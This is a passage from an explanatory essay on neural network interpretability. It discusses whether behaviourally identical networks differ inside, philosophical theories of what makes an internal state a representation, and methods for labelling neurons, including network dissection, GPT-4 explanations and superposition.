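The accuracies of these ten runs ranged from 91% to 99%, so they did not behave identically. The 30 recurrent networks are better evidence for the first premise, since networks that are always right on a yes-or-no task must give the same answers. But the size of a circuit is a crude measure. A network whose best pair of units succeeds 89% of the time counts as needing three. Two networks could also carry out the same steps using different numbers of units. The counts show that the networks rely on different parts, but not that they follow different algorithms. He and colleagues also work out how many interventions it takes to establish a claim of this kind.

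The order in which networks learn can also make their inner workings differ. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, 20 pairs of networks learned to recognise handwritten digits. The two networks in each pair started with identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned them in the opposite order. Both then trained on the same images of all ten digits, in the same sequence. In 16 of the 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy, within 0.2 percentage points of each other.

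The study compared their hidden layers using centred kernel alignment, a standard measure of whether two networks treat the same images as similar to one another, converted to a score on which 0 means perfect agreement. The 16 matched pairs averaged 0.139. More training did not remove the difference, and in a separate run with five pairs the score was 0.190 after 50,000 steps of shared training. New classifiers trained on the hidden layers, using 500 examples of each digit, differed in accuracy by only 0.09 points on average, so the difference was not simply that one network in each pair had learned less.

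After 10,000 steps of shared training, the matched networks were each wrong on about 1.5% of images, but partners disagreed on 2.7%. Partners that made the same mistakes would hardly ever disagree, so these must have got mostly different images wrong. The study is therefore good evidence that equal accuracy does not imply equal representations. It is weaker evidence about networks with identical behaviour, because the partners differed in behaviour as well as in their inner workings. It also covers only small networks and one collection of images.

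### Would success be a miracle?

One could accept these cases and still doubt that they matter for the best networks. Perhaps many different inner workings can produce a picture of a skull, but only one can make a network good at almost everything.

In the philosophy of science, Hilary Putnam argued that the success of our best theories in predicting new observations would be a miracle if they were not at least roughly true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this argument to neural networks, which, like theories, condense past data and predict new data. If a network's representations did not at least roughly correspond to things in the world, its success on new inputs would be a miracle too. And if all successful networks correspond to the same world, we might expect them to resemble each other.

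The argument makes it unlikely that a successful network's hidden layers contain only noise, but successful networks can still differ inside. The hidden units of A stand for two numbers, and those of B stand for their sum and difference. All four are real quantities, so both networks correspond to the world even though they represent it differently. A network can also succeed by capturing regularities that are real but shallow, such as the elliptical shape of orbits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves accept that models sometimes memorise answers or use collections of faulty heuristics.

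They also apply the argument to the researcher's explanation of a network. If an explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and the states it describes respond to interventions as they should, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation were badly wrong. This second use is more convincing because it relies on successful predictions of what happens inside the network, not only of its outputs.

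### Do networks converge?

Direct comparisons between networks offer a more empirical challenge to the first premise. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) summarises it as the claim that networks' representations become more similar as the networks grow, even when one processes images and the other text. This would suggest that they are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

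The main evidence is neighbour overlap, which is measured on a collection of captioned photographs. A photograph's neighbours in an image model are the other photographs that the model represents most similarly. Its neighbours in a language model are the photographs whose captions the model represents most similarly to its own caption. If a picture of a beagle has the same neighbours in both models, its overlap is complete. Overlap tends to rise as models become more capable.

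Researchers disagree about how far models' internal representations converge as the models grow. Larger models have more chances to match by accident, so *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* corrected the similarity scores for this. Neighbour overlap still rose with model size, but the rise in centred kernel alignment, which compares the overall arrangement, largely disappeared. The paper concluded that models converge only on which things they place close together. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that the correction can itself remove this rise when researchers apply it to the best score across many layers, and they consider global convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that capable models increasingly agree on how things relate, both nearby and overall, but agree much less on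 exact distances.

Some of the similarity between networks' internal states may have nothing to do with the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion weights and found that networks with random weights were more similar to each other than trained ones were, so a shared architecture must account for much of the resemblance. Among the trained models, similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input, before the model forms an answer, and it was greatest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that such similarity would not show that the models' states represent one underlying reality, since models that learn from similar data might well arrive at similar statistics.

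Two networks could match perfectly on these measures and still work differently inside. B's hidden layer is A's turned and stretched, so that every distance between two inputs is about 1.41 times as large. Each input therefore has the same neighbours in both networks, and A and B would be identical by both neighbour overlap and centred kernel alignment. Yet A uses both of its units and B uses only one. These measures compare how a layer arranges its inputs, but they don't measure what the rest of the network does with that arrangement.

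The constructed pairs are enough to prove the first premise, which is only that networks with the same behaviour can differ inside. Convergence is relevant to how often and how much large trained networks differ in practice. If they do come to share most of their representations, an interpretation of one network would be a good first guess about another, though researchers would still have to check it.

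### Does a hidden difference matter?

A critic of the second premise can grant that networks differ inside but deny that this matters. The philosopher Michael Dummett, whom Block quotes, held that if a robot behaved in all the ways essential to a speaker of a language, we could credit it with knowing the language as rightly as we credit a human, however different its mechanisms. Kumar and colleagues consider a more practical version of this objection, that there is no reason to care how the network draws the skull if the skull looks right.

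For some purposes, the difference in inner workings doesn't matter. A person who wants one picture of a skull, for example, can use either network. Dummett's view doesn't refute the second premise, because his view is about what we may say a speaker knows. Whether a network adds two numbers before its last step concerns its inner workings, even if the answer makes no difference to what the network knows.

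The usual argument that inner differences matter in practice is that they show up later, when a network receives new inputs, when someone modifies it or when it has to learn something else. New inputs are the weakest of these reasons here, because networks that agree on every possible input will also agree on new ones. Networks that agree only on the inputs in a test may well disagree on others.

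A better reason is that networks with the same behaviour can respond differently when modified. Changing one weight opened the evolved skull's mouth but wrecked the conventional skull. A and B both output 4 for (3, 1), but adding 0.1 to every output weight raises A's output to 4.4 and B's to 4.6, because B's unused unit now contributes. Deleting that unit would bring B's output down to 4.4. Braun and colleagues reach a related result for their simple networks. Networks that tolerate errors in their weights have to use representations specific to their task, but neither good performance on new data nor tolerance of noisy inputs restricts what the hidden layer can look like.

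Sheppard and colleagues trained small transformers on division in a finite number system, where every answer is one of 97 values. Such a network often learns its training examples long before it can solve new problems. In one typical run, it learned the training examples in fewer than 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to reach 99% accuracy on the rest. For most of that time, its accuracy on new problems stayed near zero while regular patterns slowly formed inside it. When Sheppard and colleagues rewarded regular activations, a typical network needed about one-twelfth as many steps. This suggests that orderly representations help a network to generalise. However, the extra reward might also have helped in some other way, and division with 97 values is very different from language.

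The inner difference seems to have had a smaller effect in the networks with different training histories, where it slightly changed how quickly new classifiers could learn from the hidden layers. When the classifiers had only 50 examples of each digit, those built on one history's hidden layers were 0.58 percentage points more accurate on average. With 500 examples, the advantage almost vanished.

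The effects of these internal differences appear only after someone changes the weights or builds something new on the hidden layer. A person who can only send inputs to the original network and read its outputs cannot observe them. However, a network's response to damage or retraining can fairly be called behaviour too, so these experiments do not show that a difference with no possible effect would matter.

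## What makes an internal state represent something

In network B, a hidden unit computed x₁ − x₂, but nothing later in the network used the result. Whether that unit represents the difference between the inputs depends on what makes a state represent something, which researchers disagree about. This matters because a network can understand its subject only if some of its states represent things in that subject, and to understand the network, a researcher has to find out which states do so and what they represent.

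*Use and usability*, by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, distinguishes four things that different fields look for in a representation. A state may carry information about something, the information may be useful for the system's goals, it may be in a format the system could use, and the system may actually use it. The paper sorts the resulting views into three levels. At Level 1, any state that carries information is a representation. At Level 2, the information must also be useful, in a usable format, or both. At Level 3, the state must affect what the system does. Many philosophers add that it must be possible for a representation to be wrong.

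Three cases help test these conditions. A person's heart beats faster when they are excited. A simple thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as the temperature changes and switches on the heating when the room is cold. Unit C, the extra unit in the edge detector, tracks total brightness but has an output weight of zero.

### Carrying information

One thing carries information about another if knowing the first reduces our uncertainty about the second. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses the standard measure, called mutual information:

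I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X) is the average uncertainty about X, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know Y. Suppose someone is excited half the time, and their pulse is fast 90% of the time when they are excited and slow 90% of the time when they are not. Before we take their pulse, our uncertainty is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. Afterwards it is about 0.47 bits, so the pulse carries about 0.53 bits of information about excitement. The thermostat's strip and unit C carry information too, so all three cases count as representations at Level 1.

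Level 1 is common in machine learning, where engineers can use it to compare the mathematical properties of hidden layers without first settling a philosophical dispute. But it is too broad to identify what a state stands for. The measure is symmetrical, so excitement carries as much information about the pulse as the pulse does about excitement, yet nobody thinks that excitement represents a fast pulse. A state also carries information about many things at once. For example, some cells in the primary visual cortex respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. Such a cell carries information about an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and visual texture, so at Level 1 it represents all of them.

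Level 1 also cannot account for misrepresentation. *Use and usability* gives the example of a person wearing prism glasses that flip what they see. At first they reach left for things on their right. Their visual system seems to misrepresent where things are, but it carries just as much information about the scene as anyone else's.

### A format the system could use

The retina carries information about which objects are in view, but the brain has to process its signals extensively before it can recognise those objects. Information can be present but unusable to a particular reader, as an encrypted file is to someone without the key. Researchers usually test whether information is in a usable format by training a linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of the network's activations. They assume that if the probe can recover a property, a later layer could too.

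This condition helps explain why a network has layers. Processing cannot add information about the input, so at Level 1 each layer can at best preserve the information in the layer before it. Later layers can still represent more than earlier ones at Level 2, because they put the information into a format that is easier to use.

All three test cases have a usable format. We can feel a pulse with a finger, the switch responds directly to the strip's position, and a later unit could read C if we changed one weight. The cases differ in how useful the information is. A thermostat needs to respond to the room's temperature, but total brightness doesn't help detect an edge. Brightness would help if we retrained the network to tell day from night, so whether C's information is useful depends on which tasks we consider.

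The pulse is useful mainly to someone else, such as a doctor. *Use and usability* allows for such outside users, including scientists who treat blood oxygen in a brain scan as a sign of neural activity. A researcher who reads a network's activations with a probe is also an outside user.

### Actual use

Level 3 rules out unit C, because changing its activation never changes the output. It includes the thermostat, because bending the strip by hand switches the heating on or off. Neuroscientists used the same kind of test to establish that an area of the monkey brain represents motion. The monkeys judged which way a field of dots was moving, and interfering with that area changed their judgments.

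A faster heartbeat is a harder case. It has effects, such as delivering more oxygen to the muscles, but these don't depend on its being a sign of excitement. Yetman points out that someone could use a map of Toronto to soak up spilled milk. That uses the map but not the information in it. The information in a state is used only if behaviour depends on the state in a way that fits what the state is supposed to stand for. By this test, a faster heartbeat does not represent excitement, though that might change if the brain sensed it and treated it as a sign of alarm.

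Level 3 also has a drawback, because a researcher who counted only states in use would miss some that matter for what a system can learn next. For example, someone can memorise a phrase in a foreign language by sound, without knowing what it means. The memory hardly affects their behaviour until they learn the language. *Use and usability* therefore treats the levels as suited to different questions and does not treat the higher ones as more correct.

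At a neuroscience conference in 2024, the group also informally polled visitors on which level they used when thinking about representations and which they used in their publications. Some used a lower level in their publications than in their thinking, and nobody did the reverse. A published claim that a network "represents" something may therefore use a weaker notion of representation than its author has in mind.

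### The possibility of error

If a smoke machine fills a theatre with smoke, a person who calls the fire brigade is mistaken about there being a fire, but the smoke is not. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) distinguishes information, which is always true, from representation, which may not be. A rock and a thermometer both carry information about temperature, but the thermometer also has the function of representing it, so it can get the temperature wrong.

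If sunlight warms the thermostat's strip while the room stays cold, the heating stays off. The strip is then wrong about the room's temperature, if its function is to indicate that temperature. Its designers gave it that function, so some would say that it represents the temperature only for them. A fast pulse after climbing the stairs is not an error, because the heart's function is not to indicate excitement. Similarly, if unit C gave the wrong total, nothing in the network would go wrong as a result, so there is no standard by which C would be in error.

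Philosophers require that a representation can be wrong because otherwise its content is hard to pin down. *The Concept of Representation in ML* explains this with what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose that a brain state occurs when a person sees a dog, but a horse in poor light sometimes causes it too. We want to say that the state stands for a dog and that the person has mistaken the horse for one. But if a state stood for whatever caused it, this one would stand for "a dog, or a horse in poor light", and it would be right both times. We could learn nothing about the world from such a state beyond a list of its causes.

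Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, show how the problem arises in a neural network. The task is to look at two pairs of pictures and decide whether the relation within the first pair, same or different, is also the relation within the second. Given a diamond and a square, then a smiling face and a frowning one, the answer is yes, because both pairs differ. A simple procedure for this has two intermediate steps:

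B₁ = 1 if the shapes match, otherwise 0

B₂ = 1 if the faces match, otherwise 0

The answer is yes if B₁ = B₂.

Geiger and colleagues built a small network that follows this procedure. Its first hidden layer contains a copy of the edge detector's two units for each pair. If x₃ and x₄ are numbers standing for the two faces, one unit computes max(0, x₃ − x₄) and the other computes max(0, x₄ − x₃). Both outputs are zero only when the faces match, so the two units carry B₂ together, but neither carries it alone.

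Suppose the shapes match and both faces are smiling, so the correct answer is yes. If we force B₂ to 0, the network's answer becomes no, because it now represents the faces as different when they are the same. B₂ therefore meets the conditions of information, use and possible error.

A network can also make such a mistake without anyone interfering. Suppose a trained network follows the procedure almost perfectly, but one particular pair of different faces puts it into the state it normally has for matching faces, so it gives the wrong answer. We would naturally say that it misrepresented those two faces as the same, and that this explains the wrong answer. But we could also say that the state stands for "the faces match, or they are this particular pair". That description fits the network exactly, and it implies that the network followed a slightly odd procedure without any mistake.

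Geiger and colleagues conclude that a network can misrepresent something only if we are sometimes entitled to prefer a simpler description that fits the network less exactly. They suggest two reasons for preferring one. The system around the network may treat answers that don't fit the simpler description as errors and correct them, or the simpler description may better predict what the network does in general. The first reason applies most clearly during training, when wrong answers lead to changes in the weights. Once the weights are fixed, the case for the simpler description depends more on how well it predicts the network's behaviour, or on what the training was correcting for.

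### Success and robust behaviour

The philosopher Nicholas Shea (2018) uses correct representation to explain why a system succeeds and misrepresentation to explain why it fails. Yetman thinks this ties representation too closely to success. Someone who uses a map of Toronto in the normal way will reliably reach their destination, while someone who lines up the map's north with the compass's south will reliably get lost. If representation required success, we would have to say that only the first person had a map.

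Yetman therefore requires robust behaviour instead, which is behaviour that small changes in circumstances would not disrupt. A state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman offers these conditions as jointly sufficient and leaves open whether each is necessary. Robustness matters because representations are good at explaining it. A squirrel can reach a bird feeder under many different conditions. If it represents where the feeder is, one explanation covers all these cases, whereas an account of its nerves and muscles would differ each time.

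The edge detector supports Yetman's point. If we swap its two output labels, its accuracy falls from 97% to 3%, but its hidden units work exactly as before. Neither a very low score nor a high one shows whether a network has representations.

The map is a less convincing example against Shea's own theory. A map has its content because a mapmaker drew it to match the city, however badly someone uses it later. Units A and B had no such maker, and in a trained network, training sets the standard of success. On Shea's theory, content depends on that history, so the units can still represent brightness after we swap the labels. Yetman's argument is stronger against the idea that a representation has to lead to success every time.

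Yetman also does not require that a representation be capable of being wrong. There are two arguments for leaving this condition out. First, an inaccurate representation can still lead to success. A map that shows only the highways correctly is mostly inaccurate, but it works perfectly for a driver who stays on them. Second, knowledge is a kind of representation, and nobody can know something false. Neither argument is decisive. If the map is mostly inaccurate, then it can be wrong. And a state that counts as knowledge could still have been false if the world had been different, in which case we would have called it a mistaken belief.

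Without the error condition, a thermostat also seems to meet Yetman's criteria, since it keeps a room warm in all sorts of weather. This is awkward because Yetman contrasts representations with reflexes, in which a stimulus directly triggers a response, and a thermostat works much like a reflex.

### Where content comes from

A state may meet all these conditions without it being clear what it stands for. One answer is that its causal role inside the system determines this. On this view, B₂ stands for matching faces because it depends on the two faces and helps to determine the answer in the right way. Geiger and colleagues favour this view for intermediate states, but they assume that the inputs and outputs already have content. If we fed the same network musical notes instead of faces, the same two units would indicate matching notes. We can tell from their role inside the network that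 they compare two inputs, but not what the inputs are.

Another suggestion is that a set of states gets its content from having the same structure as the thing it represents, as a map does. Yetman describes an experiment by Patel and Pavlick (2022), who gave a language model 60 examples of numerical colour codes with their names, then asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34% of the time. This figure was 36% when the researchers rotated the codes, which changed every colour's code but kept the relations between colours, and 13% when they shuffled the codes at random.

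Yetman concludes that the model had learned the structure of colour instead of memorising pairs. However, the same structure fits both the real codes and the rotated ones, so structure alone cannot determine which colours the states stand for. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue more generally that mappings between two sets of things are too easy to find.

Teleosemantics is a family of philosophical theories that base a state's content on its function. A state represents what it is supposed to indicate, and its history determines what that is. In the classic versions, the relevant history is mostly evolution, so a computer program would have no content. Shea allows three kinds of history, according to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025): natural selection, contribution to an individual's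 survival, and learning from feedback. Training a network most resembles learning from feedback.

History-based theories have the odd consequence that two identical systems can differ in what their states represent. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing an exact copy of a person. This "Swampman" would behave like the original but have no history, so on these theories its brain states would at first represent nothing. Shea accepts this, but thinks they would acquire content as Swampman interacted with the world and learned from the results. Similarly, if chance produced a file with the same weights as a trained network, the two networks would give identical outputs and respond identically to every intervention, yet only the trained network's states would have content. A theory based on causal role would treat the two alike. If the historical theory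 is right, we can't determine what a network's states represent from its weights and activations alone, because we also need to know how it was trained.

### Can a network trained only on text refer to things?

Content might also come from a connection to the outside world, which is hard to assess in language models. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols in a computer could mean anything apart from what people read into them. Someone learning Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary alone would only get from one unfamiliar string of symbols to another. Language models use vectors instead of symbols, but they also learn from text, so Coelho Mollo and Millière call the same difficulty in these models the vector grounding problem.

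Bender and Koller (2020) illustrated the difficulty with a hypothetical octopus that taps an underwater telegraph cable between two islands. It knows no English, but it detects patterns in the messages and eventually starts sending replies. Even if its messages about coconuts sound sensible, it has no connection with coconuts, and the messages seem to have meaning only for the islanders.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that language models can overcome the vector grounding problem. They distinguish five things that people call grounding, such as linking words to sensory experience, to other words or to a database. Four of these link one representation to another, or depend on such a link, so they don't explain how any representation connects to the world. The fifth, referential grounding, is the one that matters here, because it connects a representation to the thing it is about. The final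 version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) gives two conditions for it. An internal state must have suitable causal and informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

They argue that text is enough to meet the first condition. People write about things they have seen and done, so their text carries information about those things, and a model trained on it has an indirect link to them. Similarly, most people have never come across enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have heard or read about it.

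The second condition is harder to meet, because a language model's immediate function is to predict the next piece of text. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to the further training that turns such a model into a chatbot. People rank its answers partly on truthfulness, and the training favours internal states that lead to highly ranked answers. Whether an answer is true depends on the world, so these states acquire the function of carrying information about the world, and they misrepresent it when they lead to a false answer.

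Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that this connection belongs to the people who rank the answers. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, so flies have shaped its visual system, but training penalises a language model's false statement only if a person notices it. This is a serious objection to the argument from human rankings, because training will also reward a false belief that people share. We could equally say that the model's states have the function of tracking what people accept as true. The objection is weaker when something other than a person's opinion determines success. In a later summary of their argument, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention models that control robots, where training favours states that help the robot to act successfully, although those models do not learn from text alone.

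Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text alone may sometimes be enough. A network that predicts legal moves in a board game may develop states that track the board, because this helps it predict them. The Othello networks that often misplaced the pieces but got the legal moves right are a reason for caution. Training may have given their states the function of tracking which moves are legal rather than where the pieces are.

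Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reject the whole approach. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, they argue that words have a meaning on a given occasion only because a speaker intends one. If someone says "A bat is stuck in the window", their intention determines whether they mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models have no such intentions, so their sentences have no literal meaning. One reply is that a model can defer to the people whose words it learned from. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a person can repeat a remark about a bat without knowing which kind the speaker meant, but then the first speaker's intention fixes the meaning. A model that writes a new sentence usually has no such speaker to defer to.

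Their argument is about sentences, while Coelho Mollo and Millière begin with internal states and do not claim that a model understands or intends anything. Both views could be partly right. If the word "bat" produces different activations in a sentence about caves and a sentence about cricket, and the difference affects what the model writes next, a researcher has something to interpret even if the model's sentences are not genuine statements, and can do so without settling whether the model has intentions or beliefs.

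### Labelling a state whose content is in dispute

Biologists have known for decades that certain cells in a frog's brain respond to small, dark, moving objects and make the frog snap at them. Philosophers still disagree about whether the cells represent "frog food" or "small moving object".

We can construct a similar case for a network using the tag in the horse photographs. Suppose a hidden unit, T, becomes active whenever the tag is present, and its activation makes the output "horse" more likely. Someone pastes the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, T becomes active, and the network outputs "horse".

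If T stands for what reliably causes it, its content is "there is a tag". T is then correct about the Ferrari photograph, and the mistake comes later, when the network treats a tag as evidence of a horse. If T stands for what made it useful in training, its content is probably "there is a horse", because training strengthened T for leading to correct answers about horses. T itself is then wrong about the photograph. If only its role inside the network matters, T stands for something like "this counts towards answering 'horse'". People who agree that training fixes the content could still disagree about T, as they do about the frog, because training rewarded correct answers about horses but T produced them by responding to tags.

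These theories give the same account of every activation and output but differ on which step was the mistake, and further measurements of the same network may not settle that. The choice of label still matters in practice. An engineer who reads "horse detector" will expect T to respond to horses without tags, which it doesn't. One who reads "tag detector" will predict T's activations correctly but won't learn why the network relies on T. A researcher can avoid both problems by recording separately what activates T, what happens to the output when T changes, and what the training rewarded. A short name for T can then summarise these findings.

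Williams and colleagues note that researchers use the word "feature" both for an internal component and for the property it stands for. This makes it easy to skip the step of showing that the component represents the property. "We found a horse feature" might mean only that some unit affects the answer "horse", or it might mean that the unit represents horses, which needs further evidence. Common methods can fail to distinguish these two claims. Williams and colleagues cite the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's argument that one technique for erasing a concept from a network's activations cannot distinguish the intended content from other content mixed up with it. Researchers who used the photographs to erase "horse" could easily erase "tag" as well.

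With T, we at least have words for both candidates. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that some states in language models may have "alien" contents, meaning that the states track distinctions that matter for prediction but that people do not make. Any short label for such a state would be an approximation, and researchers would have to test how far predictions based on it hold.

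## What single neurons can and cannot tell us

If each neuron in a network stood for exactly one concept, a researcher could interpret the network by labelling each neuron. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular introduction, describes the obvious first step, which is to give the network many inputs and note when each neuron is active. A neuron that is active whenever the input involves a dog, and never otherwise, probably represents dogs.

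### Matching neurons to labelled pictures

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, turned this idea into a measurement for image classifiers. They studied convolutional networks, in which each unit applies the same weights at every position in a picture. Each unit therefore produces a grid of activations for each picture that roughly shows where it is active.

They first merged several collections of labelled pictures into one covering more than a thousand concepts, including scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, so one black pixel might be labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

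Next they ran the network on every picture and set a threshold for each unit, high enough that the unit's activation exceeded it at only 0.5% of all positions. They enlarged each map to the size of its picture and marked the pixels above the threshold. These pixels are the unit's mask, M. The pixels that have the label for a given concept form a second mask, L. The score compares the two masks across the whole collection:

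IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

IoU, or "intersection over union", is the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one. Suppose a unit's mask covers 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 1,500, and 500 pixels are in both. The union then has 2,000 pixels, so the score is 500 / 2,000 = 0.25.

Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for a concept if its score was above 0.04. If several concepts passed, they used the one with the highest score as the label. This threshold is low, since two masks of equal size would pass if only 8% of each overlapped the other. But high scores are hard to get, because a unit's mask covers only about 0.5% of the total area. Even a perfect detector for something that covers 5% of the area could score only about 0.1. Bau and colleagues' project page includes units that score 0.087 and 0.293. Changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but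 hardly affects which networks have more of them.

The researchers also asked people whether the labels fitted. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network trained here to recognise places, people could interpret 194 of the 256 units. For those units, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by humans. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, because the collection had too few words for simple colours and textures. The method can only assign labels from that collection. It labelled one unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

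The score also shows only that a unit is active where the concept appears. Unit C in the edge detector, which tracked brightness but had no effect on the output, could have scored well on a similar test.

### Rotating the readable neurons away

Before this study, other researchers had reported that random mixtures of units were as easy to interpret as single units. If so, there would be nothing special about neurons. Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the 256-dimensional activation space of AlexNet's last convolutional layer at random. A rotation replaces every unit with a mixture of all the units but preserves the distances and angles between activation vectors. With only two units, a 45-degree rotation would be:

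h₁′ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2

h₂′ = (h₂ − h₁)/√2

Suppose h₁ responds to lamps and h₂ to bicycle wheels. A lamp's vector changes from (1, 0) to (0.71, −0.71), and a wheel's from (0, 1) to (0.71, 0.71). The first new unit responds equally to lamps and wheels, so it is a poor detector of either.

The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it. If Q is the rotation, r is the rotated layer's output and g is the rest of the original network, then replacing g with g′(r) = g(Qᵀr) gives exactly the same output for every picture. Yet the rotated layer had detectors for 80% fewer concepts, and smaller rotations reduced the number by less.

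Networks with the same accuracy can therefore differ greatly in readability. The two versions make the same decisions about every picture, but one has detectors for five times as many concepts as the other. The result also shows that training had aligned concepts with single neurons far more often than chance would, probably because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which makes a neuron different from an arbitrary mixture of neurons. The rotated layer still contains the concepts, and a researcher who knew the rotation Q could recover all of them, but would miss most of them by examining the units separately.

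### Asking a language model for the labels

In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had a language model write the labels for neurons instead of taking them from a fixed list of concepts. As DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026) explains, they used GPT-4 to study the neurons of GPT-2, a smaller and older model. GPT-4 read pieces of text along with a neuron's activation at each word and proposed a description of what activated the neuron. GPT-4 then used only that description to predict the neuron's activations on other text. The score measured how well the predictions matched the real activations.

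Suppose a neuron's label is "Canadian cities" and the text is "The Toronto train left". GPT-4 might predict activations of 0, 10, 0, 0 for the four words, on a scale from 0 to 10. If the real activations are 0, 9, 1, 0, the match is very good. If they are 0, 9, 0, 8, the neuron is also activated by something about "left" that the label doesn't cover.

By the project's most generous measure, only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable. Part of the problem may have been the method. *NeuronScope* (2026) criticises work of this kind for giving a single description to neurons that respond to several patterns, which produces vague labels, and for not revising descriptions that fit the activations badly. A low score can mean that the neuron has no simple description or that the describer failed to find one. High scores also need careful interpretation, because even features from untrained networks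 can score well.

### Three features in two neurons

A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things. The most famous one, in the 2014 image classifier InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation for such neurons has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap.

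For example, we can fit three features into two neurons by spacing their directions 120 degrees apart. The activations can be negative in this example:

Lamp: (1, 0)

Wheel: (−0.5, 0.87)

Dog: (−0.5, −0.87)

A later unit measures how strongly a feature is present by multiplying the activation vector by the feature's direction, entry by entry, adding the results and replacing a negative sum with zero. If only a lamp is present, the sums are 1 for lamp and −0.5 for each of the others, which gives the correct readings of 1, 0 and 0. If a lamp and a wheel are both present, their vectors add to (0.5, 0.87), and each gets a reading of only 0.5. If all three features are present, the vectors cancel and every reading is zero.

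These errors matter little if the features are rare. If each independently appears in 1% of pictures, two or more appear together in only about 0.03%. Large networks also have much more room for features, because a space with thousands of dimensions contains a huge number of almost perpendicular directions.

In this example, the first neuron responds to lamps, wheels and dogs, which have nothing in common except that they rarely appear together. We would learn almost nothing from its label about how the network categorises its inputs. This is why many researchers stopped studying neurons directly and trained sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks meant to separate the overlapping features.

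Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition, though. After the 45-degree rotation, both neurons responded to lamps and wheels, although there were only two features and their directions were perpendicular. The things a neuron responds to may also be related in a way that researchers have missed.

### Re-reading the cat and the car

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had made this mistake. Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, helped find the original evidence for superposition and started the 2023 labelling project. Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis.

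On the new reading, the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. Fox faces, flames and jets of water also activate it, while round shapes suppress it. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article in the Chinese technology press (高, 2026), explains how the mistake could have happened. Researchers had relied on synthetic pictures, which a program adjusts until the neuron is as active as possible. Because the training data contained so many cats and dogs, the program tended to add whiskers and fur whether or not they were needed to activate the neuron. Cammarata's team kept the program closer to the activations that real photographs produce and also looked at what suppressed each neuron.

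"Cat face or car front" and "V shape" both fit the original pictures. Similarly, if a horse in poor light is sometimes mistaken for a dog, both "dog" and "a dog, or a horse in poor light" fit what causes the response. The two descriptions of the neuron make different predictions about new pictures, and the fox faces and flames support "V shape". A count of the V-shaped things that fail to activate the neuron would strengthen the case.

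The second example was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons in the next layer. They concluded that the network was storing "car" across these neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. Cammarata says the supposed dog neurons respond to anything symmetrical that faces the camera, and that their signals go to separate circuits for cars and dogs. This was the only such circuit in the original paper, and Cammarata knows of no other in the published research.

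Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the image model InceptionV1. In the essay's most striking result, Cammarata trained a network of similar size on the same data but with a modern design called ConvNeXt, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. The design's improvements include residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that information can bypass the layer. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. In the smaller ones, a single neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars.

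This is good evidence that a network can perform a hard task with mostly readable neurons. But it compares two designs, so it does not show that the old network's last layer was readable all along. Cammarata's evidence for that claim comes from a retrained copy of InceptionV1, where even the least readable neurons he followed had broadened to respond to related concepts rather than arbitrary mixtures.

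In another experiment, researchers cut one of InceptionV1's layers from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The ten neurons responded to broader features. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten that had responded to curves at different angles. This counts against superposition as a general response to a shortage of neurons, which should have made each neuron respond to a mix of unrelated features. But curves may be a weak test, because superposition works best for features that rarely occur together, and most photographs contain many curves.

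### What "90%" counts

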